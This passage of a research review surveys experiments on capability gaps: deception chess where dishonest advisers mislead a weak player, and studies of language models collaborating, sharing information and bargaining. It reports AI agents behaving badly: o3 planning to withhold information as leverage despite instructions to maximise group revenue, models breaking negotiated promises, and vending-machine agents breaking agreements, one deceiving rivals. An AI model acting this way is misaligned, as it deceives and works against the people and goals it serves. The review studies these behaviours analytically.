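Both kinds of adviser would have to understand people as well as chess. The hostile one needs moves that look good but fail several turns later, because an obvious blunder would give it away. If it recommends too many strong moves while trying to win trust, the player may reach a position that is easy to win without help. The friendly one also has trouble earning trust, because a hostile adviser could offer the same assurances and the best move may look bizarre. It may do better to recommend a slightly weaker move that the player can see is good, much as the engines built for Maia did better with moves that a weak partner could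 continue. Miller and colleagues also suggest giving the player several advisers at once and letting them argue.

### Two games of deception chess

In 2023, users of the web forum LessWrong tried the version with several advisers, all of them human. *Deception Chess* (2023), by Zane, the forum user who organised the games, describes the first one. A weak player faces a stronger opponent and has three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser is honest and the other two are trying to make the player lose. The player doesn't know which is which, discusses the moves with all three and makes the final choice.

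In the first game, the player, Alex, played at the equivalent of about 800–900 on the US Chess Federation's scale, and the advisers at about 1500–1600. The opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200–1300. The game took about two and a half of the three hours allowed.

Alex won, but at the end put a 70% probability on the wrong adviser being the honest one. That adviser, aphyer, had given mostly good advice to build trust and betray it later, but the opponent played so badly that the betrayal never came. On move 21, aphyer warned that a queen move favoured by the other advisers could get the queen into trouble and might be a plot. In fact, aphyer had invented this danger to make Alex play a weaker move, but later computer analysis showed that it was real, so the warning had accidentally prevented a serious mistake. Later, Zane, the honest adviser, suggested giving up material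 to reach a simple winning position, but everyone was too suspicious to accept.

Alex tried to judge the moves and spent little effort testing the advisers. He avoided positions that looked risky and took agreement between all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. He would never have thought of many of the suggestions he recognised as good, and he found it much easier to judge a move than to come up with one.

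The win is weaker evidence of good judgement than it seems. For the middle of Zane's estimates, the Elo formula predicts a score of about 9% for Alex alone against this opponent and about 85% for an adviser. A player who picked one of the three advisers at random and obeyed them all game could therefore expect about 28%, even if following a dishonest adviser always led to a loss. Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid this problem, where the player has so little chance alone that even blind obedience would help.

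The second game had a wider skill gap. Max was new to chess, while the advisers all had Chess.com ratings of about 1900. Their opponent was a program with a somewhat inflated rating of 1400. Max was unsure of chess notation and at least once played a different move from the one the advisers had agreed on. On move 22, with time running short, a dishonest adviser called Blake suggested capturing a rook. Conor, the honest one, insisted that it was a terrible blunder. Max captured the rook immediately and was checkmated twelve moves later.

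Afterwards Max said he had been sure that Blake was lying, though he may have become sure only after the capture. He hadn't realised there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he correctly named the other with 90% confidence. Max still lost, while the player who misjudged his advisers won. Knowing who is lying doesn't tell a player which move is good, and a player who doesn't know can still benefit from a liar's good moves.

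Zane noticed that the advisers in the second game could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max and had to argue from general principles. This put Conor at a disadvantage, because a dishonest adviser can also cite a sound principle, and only the details of the position show whether it applies. If that is typical, a wider skill gap hurts the honest adviser more than the dishonest ones. But the two games also had different players, opponents and advisers, so the difference in skill may not explain the difference in results.

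Zane never organised a third game. One win in two is compatible with almost any success rate (the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 99%), so these games can't show how often a weak player would win with such advisers. They are useful mainly as a trial of the design.

### Whether a novice's confusion spoils the experiment

Zane listed Max's trouble with notation and the shortage of time as confounders. A commenter objected that both belong in the experiment, because people who take advice from a far more capable AI system will misunderstand instructions, make simple errors and run out of time. A good adviser should anticipate such errors, and the game is partly meant to test whether human advisers can.

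Another commenter, Bezzi, accepted the point about time but not the one about notation. Almost every legal move in a chess position is bad, so a beginner who keeps making the wrong move by accident would lose even with three honest advisers. Bezzi compared the game to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who has never written code, and thought that nobody would ask such a person to make a powerful AI system safe. The reply was that today's experts may understand that task about as well as the grandmother understands programming. Zane agreed with Bezzi about the notation, and thought that people in the real situation will know what their goal is, even if they do not know which actions will achieve it.

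Both sides have a point, because confusion can arise with or without deception. An honest adviser could have stopped the game to explain the notation, and all three advisers had a reason to agree to this, since it would make them appear helpful. Max's confusion would be partly an effect of deception if he refused such a lesson because he feared a trick, but not if he just misread a square. The games as played don't distinguish these cases.

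A control game could separate the effect of dishonest advice from the effect of trouble with notation. The same novice would play the same opponent with three honest advisers, and the difference between the results would show how much dishonest advice hurt the novice's play. The advisers could point to squares on a shared board to remove trouble with notation entirely, or the experimenter could keep notation in both conditions.

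Commenters also disagreed about how to get more data. One suggested several games of 20 or 30 minutes, in which the player would consult the advisers only at critical moments. Zane doubted that the player could weigh three opinions in so little time. Another commenter asked why the players didn't use a game with luck or hidden information, which might resemble real decisions more closely. Luck would make it harder to find three levels of player who reliably beat each other. According to figures one commenter cited, someone one standard deviation better than their opponent wins about 73% of chess games but only 54% of backgammon games, so an experimenter would need many more games of backgammon to measure the effect of bad advice. Language models with access to chess engines could now play all five parts, as another comment proposes, though this would again raise the question of how well they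 stand in for people.

### What two people have in common

Human experts have a lot in common with the novices they help, and much of it makes the difference in expertise easier to overcome. The partners in the postcard task spoke the same language and had the same sense of what stands out in a picture. An expert on New York also had to learn its landmarks once and may remember what confuses a stranger. An engine trained by self-play was once a weak player too, but it never had a human beginner's habits.

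A shared psychology can also help an adviser deceive, as the dishonest advisers knew which bad moves would tempt an amateur because they had learned chess as people do. Miller and colleagues point out that a chess engine would have to learn this from human games. The first deception game may overstate how well a person can resist an AI adviser, because its dishonest advisers were only moderately strong and misread the position themselves. It may instead understate that resistance, because an engine without experience of people might lie less convincingly.

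People can usually punish an expert who misleads them. A doctor can lose a licence, and a colleague who gives bad advice may lose friends. The deception games removed these penalties because everyone had agreed that the liars should lie. In the judgement experiments, by contrast, people may have given a weaker partner's view extra weight partly out of politeness, to avoid conflict. Neither design shows how a weaker party could penalise a much stronger adviser that didn't care about its reputation.

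People also switch between the roles of expert and novice during a conversation. Jacoby and Gonzales, in *The Constitution of Expert-Novice in Scientific Discourse*, analysed the meetings of a university physics team. Senior status and expertise sometimes went together, but who counted as the expert could shift from one moment to the next. A student may know more than a professor about the instrument on the bench. Such reversals let the weaker party contribute knowledge and use it to test the stronger one. They would be rare if one party knew more about almost every subject.

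Of the eight features of a capability gap, these studies reproduce private knowledge best, since the New York experts knew names that the novices didn't and the chess advisers saw dangers that the players missed. The skill difference is mostly modest, although Bahrami and colleagues could adjust it by adding noise. Checkability ranges from high in the postcard task, where the novice could look at the picture, to low in the second deception game. One-sided prediction is weak because people with a common background can often guess each other's thoughts. Influence is strong in deception chess, where advisers argue freely and some of them lie. Deception chess is also the only design with a conflict of goals that the weaker party can't resolve. Dependence is mutual in the postcard task, but a sharp-eyed observer can do without a poor one, and the chess advisers needed the player only because the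 rules gave the player the final move. Breadth is missing from all the studies because each gap lies within one subject, and the expert thinks at human speed and can't run as multiple copies at once.

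## Strong and weak language models on shared tasks

Language models allow far larger samples than the two games of deception chess, because an experimenter can run the same pair on the same task hundreds of times. The experimenter can also adjust the capability gap by swapping one model for another. Developers often sell a model in several sizes, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, so the experimenter can change the gap in steps without switching developers. Language models can explain themselves and ask questions in ordinary language.

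To measure the gap by solo scores, researchers need a task that one model can do alone and two can do together.

### Two models with half a map each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used mazes to test 32 models. Each maze is a six-by-six grid in which about 30% of the squares are walls, and the shortest route from start to goal usually takes seven to nine steps. Two models each receive a copy of the map with about half the squares hidden, and together the two copies show the whole maze.

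The models discuss the route in any way they like. They make one move at a time, and a move counts only if both agree to it. The game ends after 50 turns or when a model uses a set phrase. Another language model then extracts the agreed route from the conversation, and a program checks it against the real maze.

If the shortest route has a steps and the pair's last valid position is b steps from the goal, the score is

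(a − b)/a.

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal in an eight-step maze scores 0.75, and the score can fall below zero if the pair moves away from the goal.

Half the models solved almost every maze alone with the full map. About a third did significantly worse when they received the same map as two half-hidden copies, which shows that combining the copies adds difficulty. Nearly all the models did even worse when they had to solve the maze with a copy of themselves. Davidson and colleagues call this drop the collaboration gap. It is the difference between one model's results alone and with a partner, so it is distinct from the capability gap between two partners.

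The drop from solo to paired performance varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve mazes alone. When each was paired with a copy of itself, o3 scored 0.88 and reached the goal in 66% of games, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.39 and reached it in 1%.

Some failures came from mismatched conventions, as in Hanabi. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. One question could have cleared this up, but the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) look the same either way, so nothing exposed the misunderstanding.

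### Who speaks first

o3 and GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. Both scores are below the 0.88 that two copies of o3 reached, even though o3 could veto any move. A veto can stop a bad step, but o3 still depends on its partner's reports for the half of the map it can't see.

The opening messages help explain the difference. When o3 went first, it defined a coordinate system, gave the starting position, described its map and asked for the missing squares, and GPT-4.1 mini took up its format. When GPT-4.1 mini went first, it explained what the map's symbols meant but did not say how it would describe positions, and o3 partly copied its style. o3 still proposed coordinates, but it no longer tried to assemble the whole map and planned only a step or so ahead.

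Davidson and colleagues turned this into a remedy they call relay inference. A strong model starts the conversation with a weak one, and after two to eight turns a second copy of the weak model replaces the strong one. A single opening message from o3 substantially raised the scores of GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At that point o3 had seen only half the map, so it couldn't have passed on a finished route. The researchers also tried the reverse, in which two weak models began and o3 later replaced one of them. This helped less, and the longer the weak models had talked, the less o3 could recover.

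The remedy saves money for someone who can afford only a few messages from the stronger model. It is less informative about lasting cooperation across a capability gap, because the stronger model leaves. The order effect may matter more for people, who usually start their conversations with AI systems and therefore set the format.

To see what good openings had in common, the researchers had language models rate conversations from 53 pairings on whether the agents had agreed on the start and goal, shared their maps and merged them. Pairings that did more of this scored higher on the task (r = 0.69). Strong models do more of it and may also have other advantages. The researchers adjusted for model strength but still describe the result as a correlation. The relay experiment is better evidence of cause because the researchers chose which agent wrote the first message.

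### Widening the gap in steps

Davidson and colleagues tested enough pairs to show what happens as the gap between the stronger and weaker models grows. The table gives average scores, most of which, for mixed pairs, have a margin of error of 0.05 to 0.11.

| Stronger model | Weaker model | Two copies of stronger | Stronger opens | Weaker opens | Two copies of weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
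| GPT-5 | GPT-5 nano | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 |

In all three families, the strongest model did worse with the weakest partner than with the middle one. A weaker partner contributes less, so this result is expected and doesn't show that inequality itself does harm.

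The opposite comparison keeps the weaker model fixed and strengthens its partner. GPT-5 nano scored 0.38 with a copy of itself, 0.65 when GPT-5 mini opened and 0.82 when GPT-5 opened. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 0.41 with itself, 0.45 with Sonnet 4 and 0.58 with Opus 4.1. In both families, the weaker model scored highest with the strongest partner.

Gemini was the exception. Flash-Lite scored 0.71 when Flash opened but only 0.54 when the stronger Pro did. Davidson and colleagues observed that Pro wrote short messages, which were enough for another copy of Pro but made work harder for Flash-Lite. Flash was more verbose and got better results with the same partner. A chess engine's best moves similarly suit only a partner of its own strength.

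The advantage of letting the stronger model open, seen in the o3 result, also did not appear in the Gemini pairs. Both did slightly better when the weaker model opened, although the differences are within the margins of error.

### The loss from splitting a task

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the loss occurred only in mazes. They gave 11 models 32 tasks of three kinds: finding paths, answering questions about networks such as family trees, and solving constraint puzzles such as timetables. Again, each partner saw only part of the information.

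Let V₁ and V₂ be the average scores of the two models when each works alone with all the information, and V₁₂ the pair's score when the information is split. The collaboration tax is

max(V₁, V₂) − V₁₂.

The tax is the stronger model's solo score minus the pair's score, so it is 0.20 if the stronger model scores 0.95 alone and the pair scores 0.75. When a model is paired with a copy of itself, its own solo score is the baseline. A weak partner need not cause any loss by this measure, since it could accurately copy out its half of the information and leave the stronger model to solve the task.

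Pairs of copies of the same model scored an average of 28% lower than the model did alone. The drop was largest on path tasks and smallest on constraint puzzles, and the weakest models lost about half their solo score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each did better on constraint puzzles when paired with a copy of itself than alone.

Sun and colleagues also gave a single model both partial views, which lowered its score by only 0.026 to 0.048 compared with when it had the complete information. Having to work with a partner accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss. In failed conversations, the models stated facts that neither of them had been given, didn't ask for what they lacked, didn't combine the two views, or accepted an answer without checking it. Most failures involved at least two of these faults. Instructions aimed at all four recovered about 38% of the loss (95% interval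 24% to 52%).

Most of this evidence comes from pairs of equally capable models. Sun and colleagues instead paired a weak model, GPT-4.1 nano, with each of three strong ones.

| Stronger model | Stronger model's own score | GPT-4.1 nano's own score | Pair, stronger opens | Pair, nano opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
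| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Every pair scored closer to the stronger model's level than to the weaker one's. But a better strong partner did not clearly help, since the three pairs scored almost the same while the strong models' own scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Having the stronger model go first did not consistently help either, and the pair with GPT-5 did better when nano went first. The order effect in the mazes may therefore depend on the task or the models.

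The paper's main text defines the "own score" as the model's score when paired with a copy of itself, but its appendix defines it as the score of a single model with all the information. The first definition seems more likely, because 0.35 would be very low for a single model on tasks chosen to be easy to solve alone. If so, the table shows how much a team's score drops when a weak model replaces one of two strong ones, which is not the same as the tax.

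Sun and colleagues call the results for mixed pairs an existence proof. Three pairs can show that a team sometimes scores closer to its stronger member, but not how often or by how much. All three pairs also use GPT-4.1 nano as the weak model, so the pattern could be specific to that model.

### Unable or unwilling to help

A low team score could mean that the models couldn't cooperate or that they chose not to. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, separated these explanations using a game where agents lose nothing by helping. Ten agents, all copies of one model, play for 20 rounds. Each agent has two tasks at a time, and each task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. On its turn, an agent can ask for pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. A public list shows who holds each piece, and agents keep the pieces they send.

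Only the copy that submits a finished task earns money for it, so sending information doesn't change the sender's earnings. However, the instructions tell every copy to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program completes about 204 tasks by always asking for what it needs, answering every request and submitting promptly.

The researchers then automated one half of the exchange at a time. If the software makes all the requests, the models only have to answer them, and a low score suggests that they are withholding information. If the software answers all the requests, the models only have to ask and submit, and a low score suggests that they can't do the work. The table gives the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

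| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did almost perfectly when the software shared information for it and very badly when it had to share information itself. The researchers also read the private notes that the models wrote before acting. In 39% of o3's notes, it planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote no such notes. A payment for each piece sent, worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output, although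 it still reached only about half the maximum.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It answered requests well but did poorly when it had to ask for information and submit the tasks itself. GPT-4.1 mini failed in both roles.

Yadav and colleagues also class o3-mini as unwilling, but this is less convincing. With nothing automated, o3-mini answered 95% of requests and completed half the possible tasks. Its score fell to 17% when the software made the requests automatically, although this should have removed one source of failure. The many automatic requests may have distracted it from submitting its own tasks. GPT-5 mini's score also fell, but it had answered only 45% of requests without automation, and payments raised its output by 75%, compared with 20% for o3-mini.

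The paper's title refers to the lack of a link between general capability and group performance. Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and Chatbot Arena ratings was 0.16. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong link in either direction is still possible. The results do show that a more capable model can be less helpful, since o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini.

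o3 was one of the better partners in the mazes, where it volunteered its map in its first message. There, neither agent could reach the goal without the other. In the information game, o3 gained nothing when another copy finished a task, and it could see a board listing what each copy had earned. Its behaviour may therefore depend more on how much it needs its partner than on any general tendency to cooperate. But every group consisted of copies of one model, so the study doesn't show how a strong model would treat a weak one.

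### When a larger model coordinates better

In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) found that larger models did better in a mixed-motive board game played without messages. Two players each decide privately who should get each of several disks, which have different values. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value.

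The researchers paired recorded choices by university students with two open models from OpenAI, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which have roughly 20 billion and 120 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). With the plain instructions, the smaller model averaged 28.5 points and the human side 18.8. The larger model also averaged 28.5, but the human side rose to 32.0. The larger model left fewer disks in dispute, and nearly all of the benefit went to the human side.

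Giving the models more time to reason did not help in the same way. In a related test, models had to choose the same option from a list as other players, as people had in the focal-point experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a randomly shuffled list.

These findings are compatible with o3's failure in the information game. Players in the board game lose points in every dispute, so a model that is better at predicting the other side's choices has a reason to use that ability. The information game needed little prediction, and its players had no individual incentive to help. Greater capability may therefore make a model better at coordinating without making it more willing to help.

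The board-game result is also narrow. It compares two sizes of one model, and the students' recorded choices could not change in response to either model. The two models never played each other, so the study shows how size affects play with people but not how unequal models interact. In other studies, unequal models trade and make contracts, and each side can respond to the other's offers.

### What else differs between two models

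Two models rarely differ only in capability. Models from the same developer may have learned from similar data and describe things in similar ways. The maze results allow a rough test of whether sharing a developer matters, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 mini scored almost the same when paired with copies of themselves (0.36 and 0.39). The table shows how each did when one of two stronger models opened.

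| Stronger model | With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | With GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Each stronger model did better with the weak partner from its own developer, by 0.13 and 0.15 points. These differences are about as large as the effect of which model opened in the o3 pair. An experimenter who widened the capability gap by switching to another developer's model could easily mistake the effect of a shared background for an effect of capability.

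Similar models may also agree too readily. In the mazes, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower between copies of one model than between different models. The copies may have understood each other better, or they may have made the same mistakes without noticing. Aharon and colleagues found that models from one family matched each other's choices more often because their answers varied less.

Instructions also affect scores, so a low score may reflect instructions that suit one model badly. Davidson and colleagues told the models that the game was timed and they should hurry, which may have discouraged some from describing their whole map first. Sun and colleagues recovered over a third of the loss by changing the instructions alone. In the tests of matching answers, Aharon and colleagues raised a mixed group of models to the human level or above by asking for the answer most culturally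 relevant to people.

The scoring can also favour some models. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes split up to explore different parts of the maze, which the instructions didn't clearly forbid. The scoring program couldn't handle this, so their score of 0.48 is too low. This may partly explain why Sonnet 4 appeared to work better with some other models than with a copy of itself.

The meaning of "stronger" is also unclear in some of these pairs. Davidson and colleagues sorted models into strength levels partly by their results in the same maze tests. Since o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve mazes alone, they seem to differ more in how they communicate than in their skill at mazes. Pairing a model with a copy of itself that has less time to reason, on a task where reasoning time matters, would come closer to isolating skill, because the two would share the same training and habits of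 expression. Larger mazes would also help with newer models, because two copies of GPT-5 already scored 0.99 on the standard size.

Of the eight features of a capability gap, these pairs reproduce skill difference in adjustable steps, though it is mixed with differences in communication. Checkability is fairly high because a model can compare a proposed move with its own part of the map, but weak models often accept answers without checking. The studies with conversation do not measure one-sided prediction, and the board game tests only how well a model anticipates people. The experimenter divides private knowledge about equally, so the stronger model doesn't hold more of it. Influence appears mainly as copying, which both the stronger and the weaker model do. Dependence is mutual in the mazes, but in the information game a sender needs nothing from the copy it helps. The instructions give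 the partners a common goal in every task except the board game, although o3 behaved as if it had rivals. These pairs reproduce breadth better than a chess engine does, because a stronger language model is usually better at many subjects, but each task uses only a small part of that advantage. Because each model takes turns with a single partner, the tasks leave out differences in speed and in the number of copies.

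## Strong and weak language models in bargaining

A buyer and a seller compete over the price, whereas two models that solve a maze together share the result. A stronger model could use its advantage in bargaining to find more good deals or to take a larger share of each one, so a study has to measure the two separately.

### How a price divides the surplus

Let c be the seller's lowest acceptable price and v the buyer's highest, so the surplus is v − c. At a price p, the seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. The seller's share of the surplus is

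(p − c)/(v − c).

Suppose the seller would accept as little as $10 and the buyer would pay up to $30, so any price in that range divides the same $20 surplus between them. At a price of $18.63, the seller gains $8.63, or 43% of the surplus. At $24.18, the seller gains $14.18, or 71%.

When the parties bargain over a single item, they lose the surplus only if they fail to agree. A hard bargainer can therefore get the larger share in almost every deal it makes and still do worse overall than an agent that settles for less but closes more deals. In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 80% of the surplus but closes only half its deals averages 40% of the available surplus, while an agent that always splits evenly and closes 90% of its deals averages 45%.

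### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic gave everyone a $100 budget. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's Slack chat without consulting the people they represented.

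Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Random assignment matters because people who chose a stronger model for themselves might also have owned better goods or set higher prices. In the real market, which was one of the all-Opus ones, agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the people they represented met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

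The table shows the estimated difference between having an Opus agent and having a Haiku agent.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals closed per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | .057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with each deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | .378 |

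The mean price across all four markets was $20.05, so changing the model on one side moved the price by about an eighth. An Opus agent and a Haiku agent sold the same lab-grown ruby in different markets. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked it down to $35. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku, with the same owner and buyer each time.

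The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. These averages cover different items, and the $5.55 difference between them is more than twice the $2.45 that Anthropic estimates for the same item. Adding $2.45 to $18.63 gives $21.08, which would raise the seller's share of the surplus from 43% to 55% under the limits of $10 and $30 assumed above. The weaker buyer would therefore lose about 12 percentage points in this example, which is a better estimate than the 28 points implied by the raw averages.

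The missed deals may have cost Haiku's users more than the worse prices did. The average person in the real market took part in 5.4 deals, as buyer or seller. Getting a price about $2.50 worse on every deal would cost that person about $14. If a typical deal had a surplus of $20, split evenly, missing two deals would cost each person $20. This is only an illustration, because the true surplus is unknown, but a study that compared only prices would leave out the losses from missed deals.

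### A disadvantage that people barely noticed

After the markets closed, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 in the middle. The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku agents. Participants also saw their results from all four markets and ranked them, still without knowing which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce (p = .345).

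Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents might lose out without realising it. The survey is consistent with this but too small to settle it. With 28 people, the true share who would prefer their Opus result could be from about 41% to 78%. They also ranked whole collections of purchases and sales, so getting a book they really wanted could easily outweigh overpaying for a lamp by a few dollars. But in an ordinary market, a person would see only one result and have even less chance of noticing what a better agent could have done.

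### How far the estimates can be trusted

The p-values imply wide 95% intervals, from about $0.30 to $5.10 for the seller's advantage and from about $0.50 to $4.40 for the buyer's. The price comparison also covers only items that sold. Anthropic points out that if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, the estimates might overstate their advantage in negotiating prices.

The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues. One told Claude it was important to seem nice and not be "a haggler". People selling a house to a stranger would have more reason to bargain hard, and they would probably check on their agent before it accepted an offer. Larger stakes could therefore widen the gap or lead people to notice it sooner.

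Anthropic also has an interest in the results, because it sells access to both models and a finding that the more capable one gets better deals is good advertising for that model. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, the company has been asking law firms how AI agents should negotiate on behalf of users. But it also published the less flattering finding that customers of its weaker model might lose money without knowing. Anthropic notes that its price results resemble those of Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), who studied how model size affects negotiating ability.

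A later study covers more models. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reports that Yale researchers had five leading models bargain with one another. The study's results are harder to assess because the university's announcement names neither the models nor the winner, though it promises some of the clearest answers yet about which system does best.

### When the stronger model ends with nothing

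In Project Deal, Anthropic settled the payments and arranged for people to hand over the goods, so an agent had little chance to agree to a sale and then back out. But many bargains require one side to act first and trust the other to act later. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a board game for two language models.

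The players cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite corner, and pay for each square with a chip of its colour. One player starts with 14 red chips, the other with 14 blue, and both have two green ones. A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each remaining chip, so the shortest route is worth 70. A player who doesn't reach it scores nothing. On the boards the researchers chose for unequal models, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. The players can promise to pay for some of each other's later moves, but can later refuse to do so. The researchers instructed every model to be selfish and to cooperate only if it would strictly benefit.

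The researchers paired OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with two partners: Claude Haiku 4.5, which they count as another strong model, and Qwen-3-30B, a small open model that they count as weak. They tested four conditions:

- **No contract:** the players rely on promises.
- **Shared points:** each player agrees to give the other part of its score if it reaches the goal, and the program transfers the points.
- **Written agreement:** another language model reads the negotiation and decides which moves the players agreed to pay for.
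- **Enforced chips:** the players approve a list of squares, and the program transfers the chips automatically.

The table gives GPT-4.1's average score first and its partner's second. Each pair of scores comes from 20 games.

| Partner | First to move | No contract | Shared points | Written agreement | Enforced chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4.1 | 69.5 / 60.5 | 68.6 / 62.4 | 54.8 / 42.5 | 60.0 / 60.0 |
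| Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 | 70.5 / 63.0 | 69.3 / 58.2 | 29.2 / 44.5 | 59.0 / 60.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 8.0 | 0.1 / 3.9 | 22.8 / 20.2 | 54.0 / 47.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B | 3.2 / 51.5 | 3.9 / 34.6 | 25.8 / 53.0 | 48.5 / 65.2 |

Without a contract, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises to GPT-4.1. When Qwen moved first, it kept 6 of 102 promises, and it used GPT-4.1's chips to reach the goal and then stopped helping. When it moved second, it kept none of 31 and rejected offers that would have helped both players, and neither got far.

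GPT-4.1 also broke promises, about a quarter of those it made to Haiku, and it outscored Haiku by seven to nine points. In both pairs, the model that kept fewer of its promises scored higher.

The weaker model exploited the stronger one, the reverse of the usual worry about powerful AI. The game's rules removed most of the stronger model's advantages. Each model needed the other's chips equally, so the stronger one could not threaten to finish alone. It also had no other trading partner and no later game in which to retaliate. Better planning could not replace a missing chip, and breaking a promise took no skill. The stronger model might have avoided the losses if it could have chosen its partners or had played Qwen before.

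Qwen may also have acted more from poor judgement than from cunning, since it averaged only 5.8 points with a copy of itself. The shared-points contract could have given Qwen a reason to help GPT-4.1 finish, but GPT-4.1 still scored almost nothing. Enforced chips worked because Qwen could no longer choose whether to hand over a chip when it was due. The same contract lowered the combined score with Haiku by 10 to 14 points, so it was useful only with Qwen, the unreliable partner.

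More capable models can break agreements more often than weaker ones. Inc. Russia describes a 2026 test by Andon Labs in which three models ran competing vending machines. Claude Opus 5, which had set a record when running a machine alone, broke 11 agreements with its rivals, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. In one case, Sol persuaded the others not to sell drinks for less than $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. These were agreements between sellers to keep prices high, so customers gained when someone broke them. The researchers regard the results as individual observations, not a reliable ranking.

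### Instructions and strategy

A better result may also come from better instructions. In Project Deal, sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from their higher asking prices. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no significant effect. Buyers who asked for aggressive negotiation did not pay less. But people chose their own instructions, so those who wanted a tough agent may have differed in other ways.

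Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled sequel, in which employees from six offices sent agents to trade books. Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected the outcome more than the instructions did. 凤凰网 reports that agents told to be tough did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their person's list so that everyone would get a book.

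The agents were also limited by how little they knew about the people they represented, and even a stronger model can't negotiate well for something its owner never mentioned. After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. According to Anthropic, this lack of information held the market back more than poor trading did.

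Instructions seem to have mattered much more in a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues describe in the journal PNAS. GlobeNewswire (2026) reports that entrants from over 40 countries designed agents that played one another in more than 180,000 negotiations, ranging from simple sales to contracts with several issues. Warm agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones.

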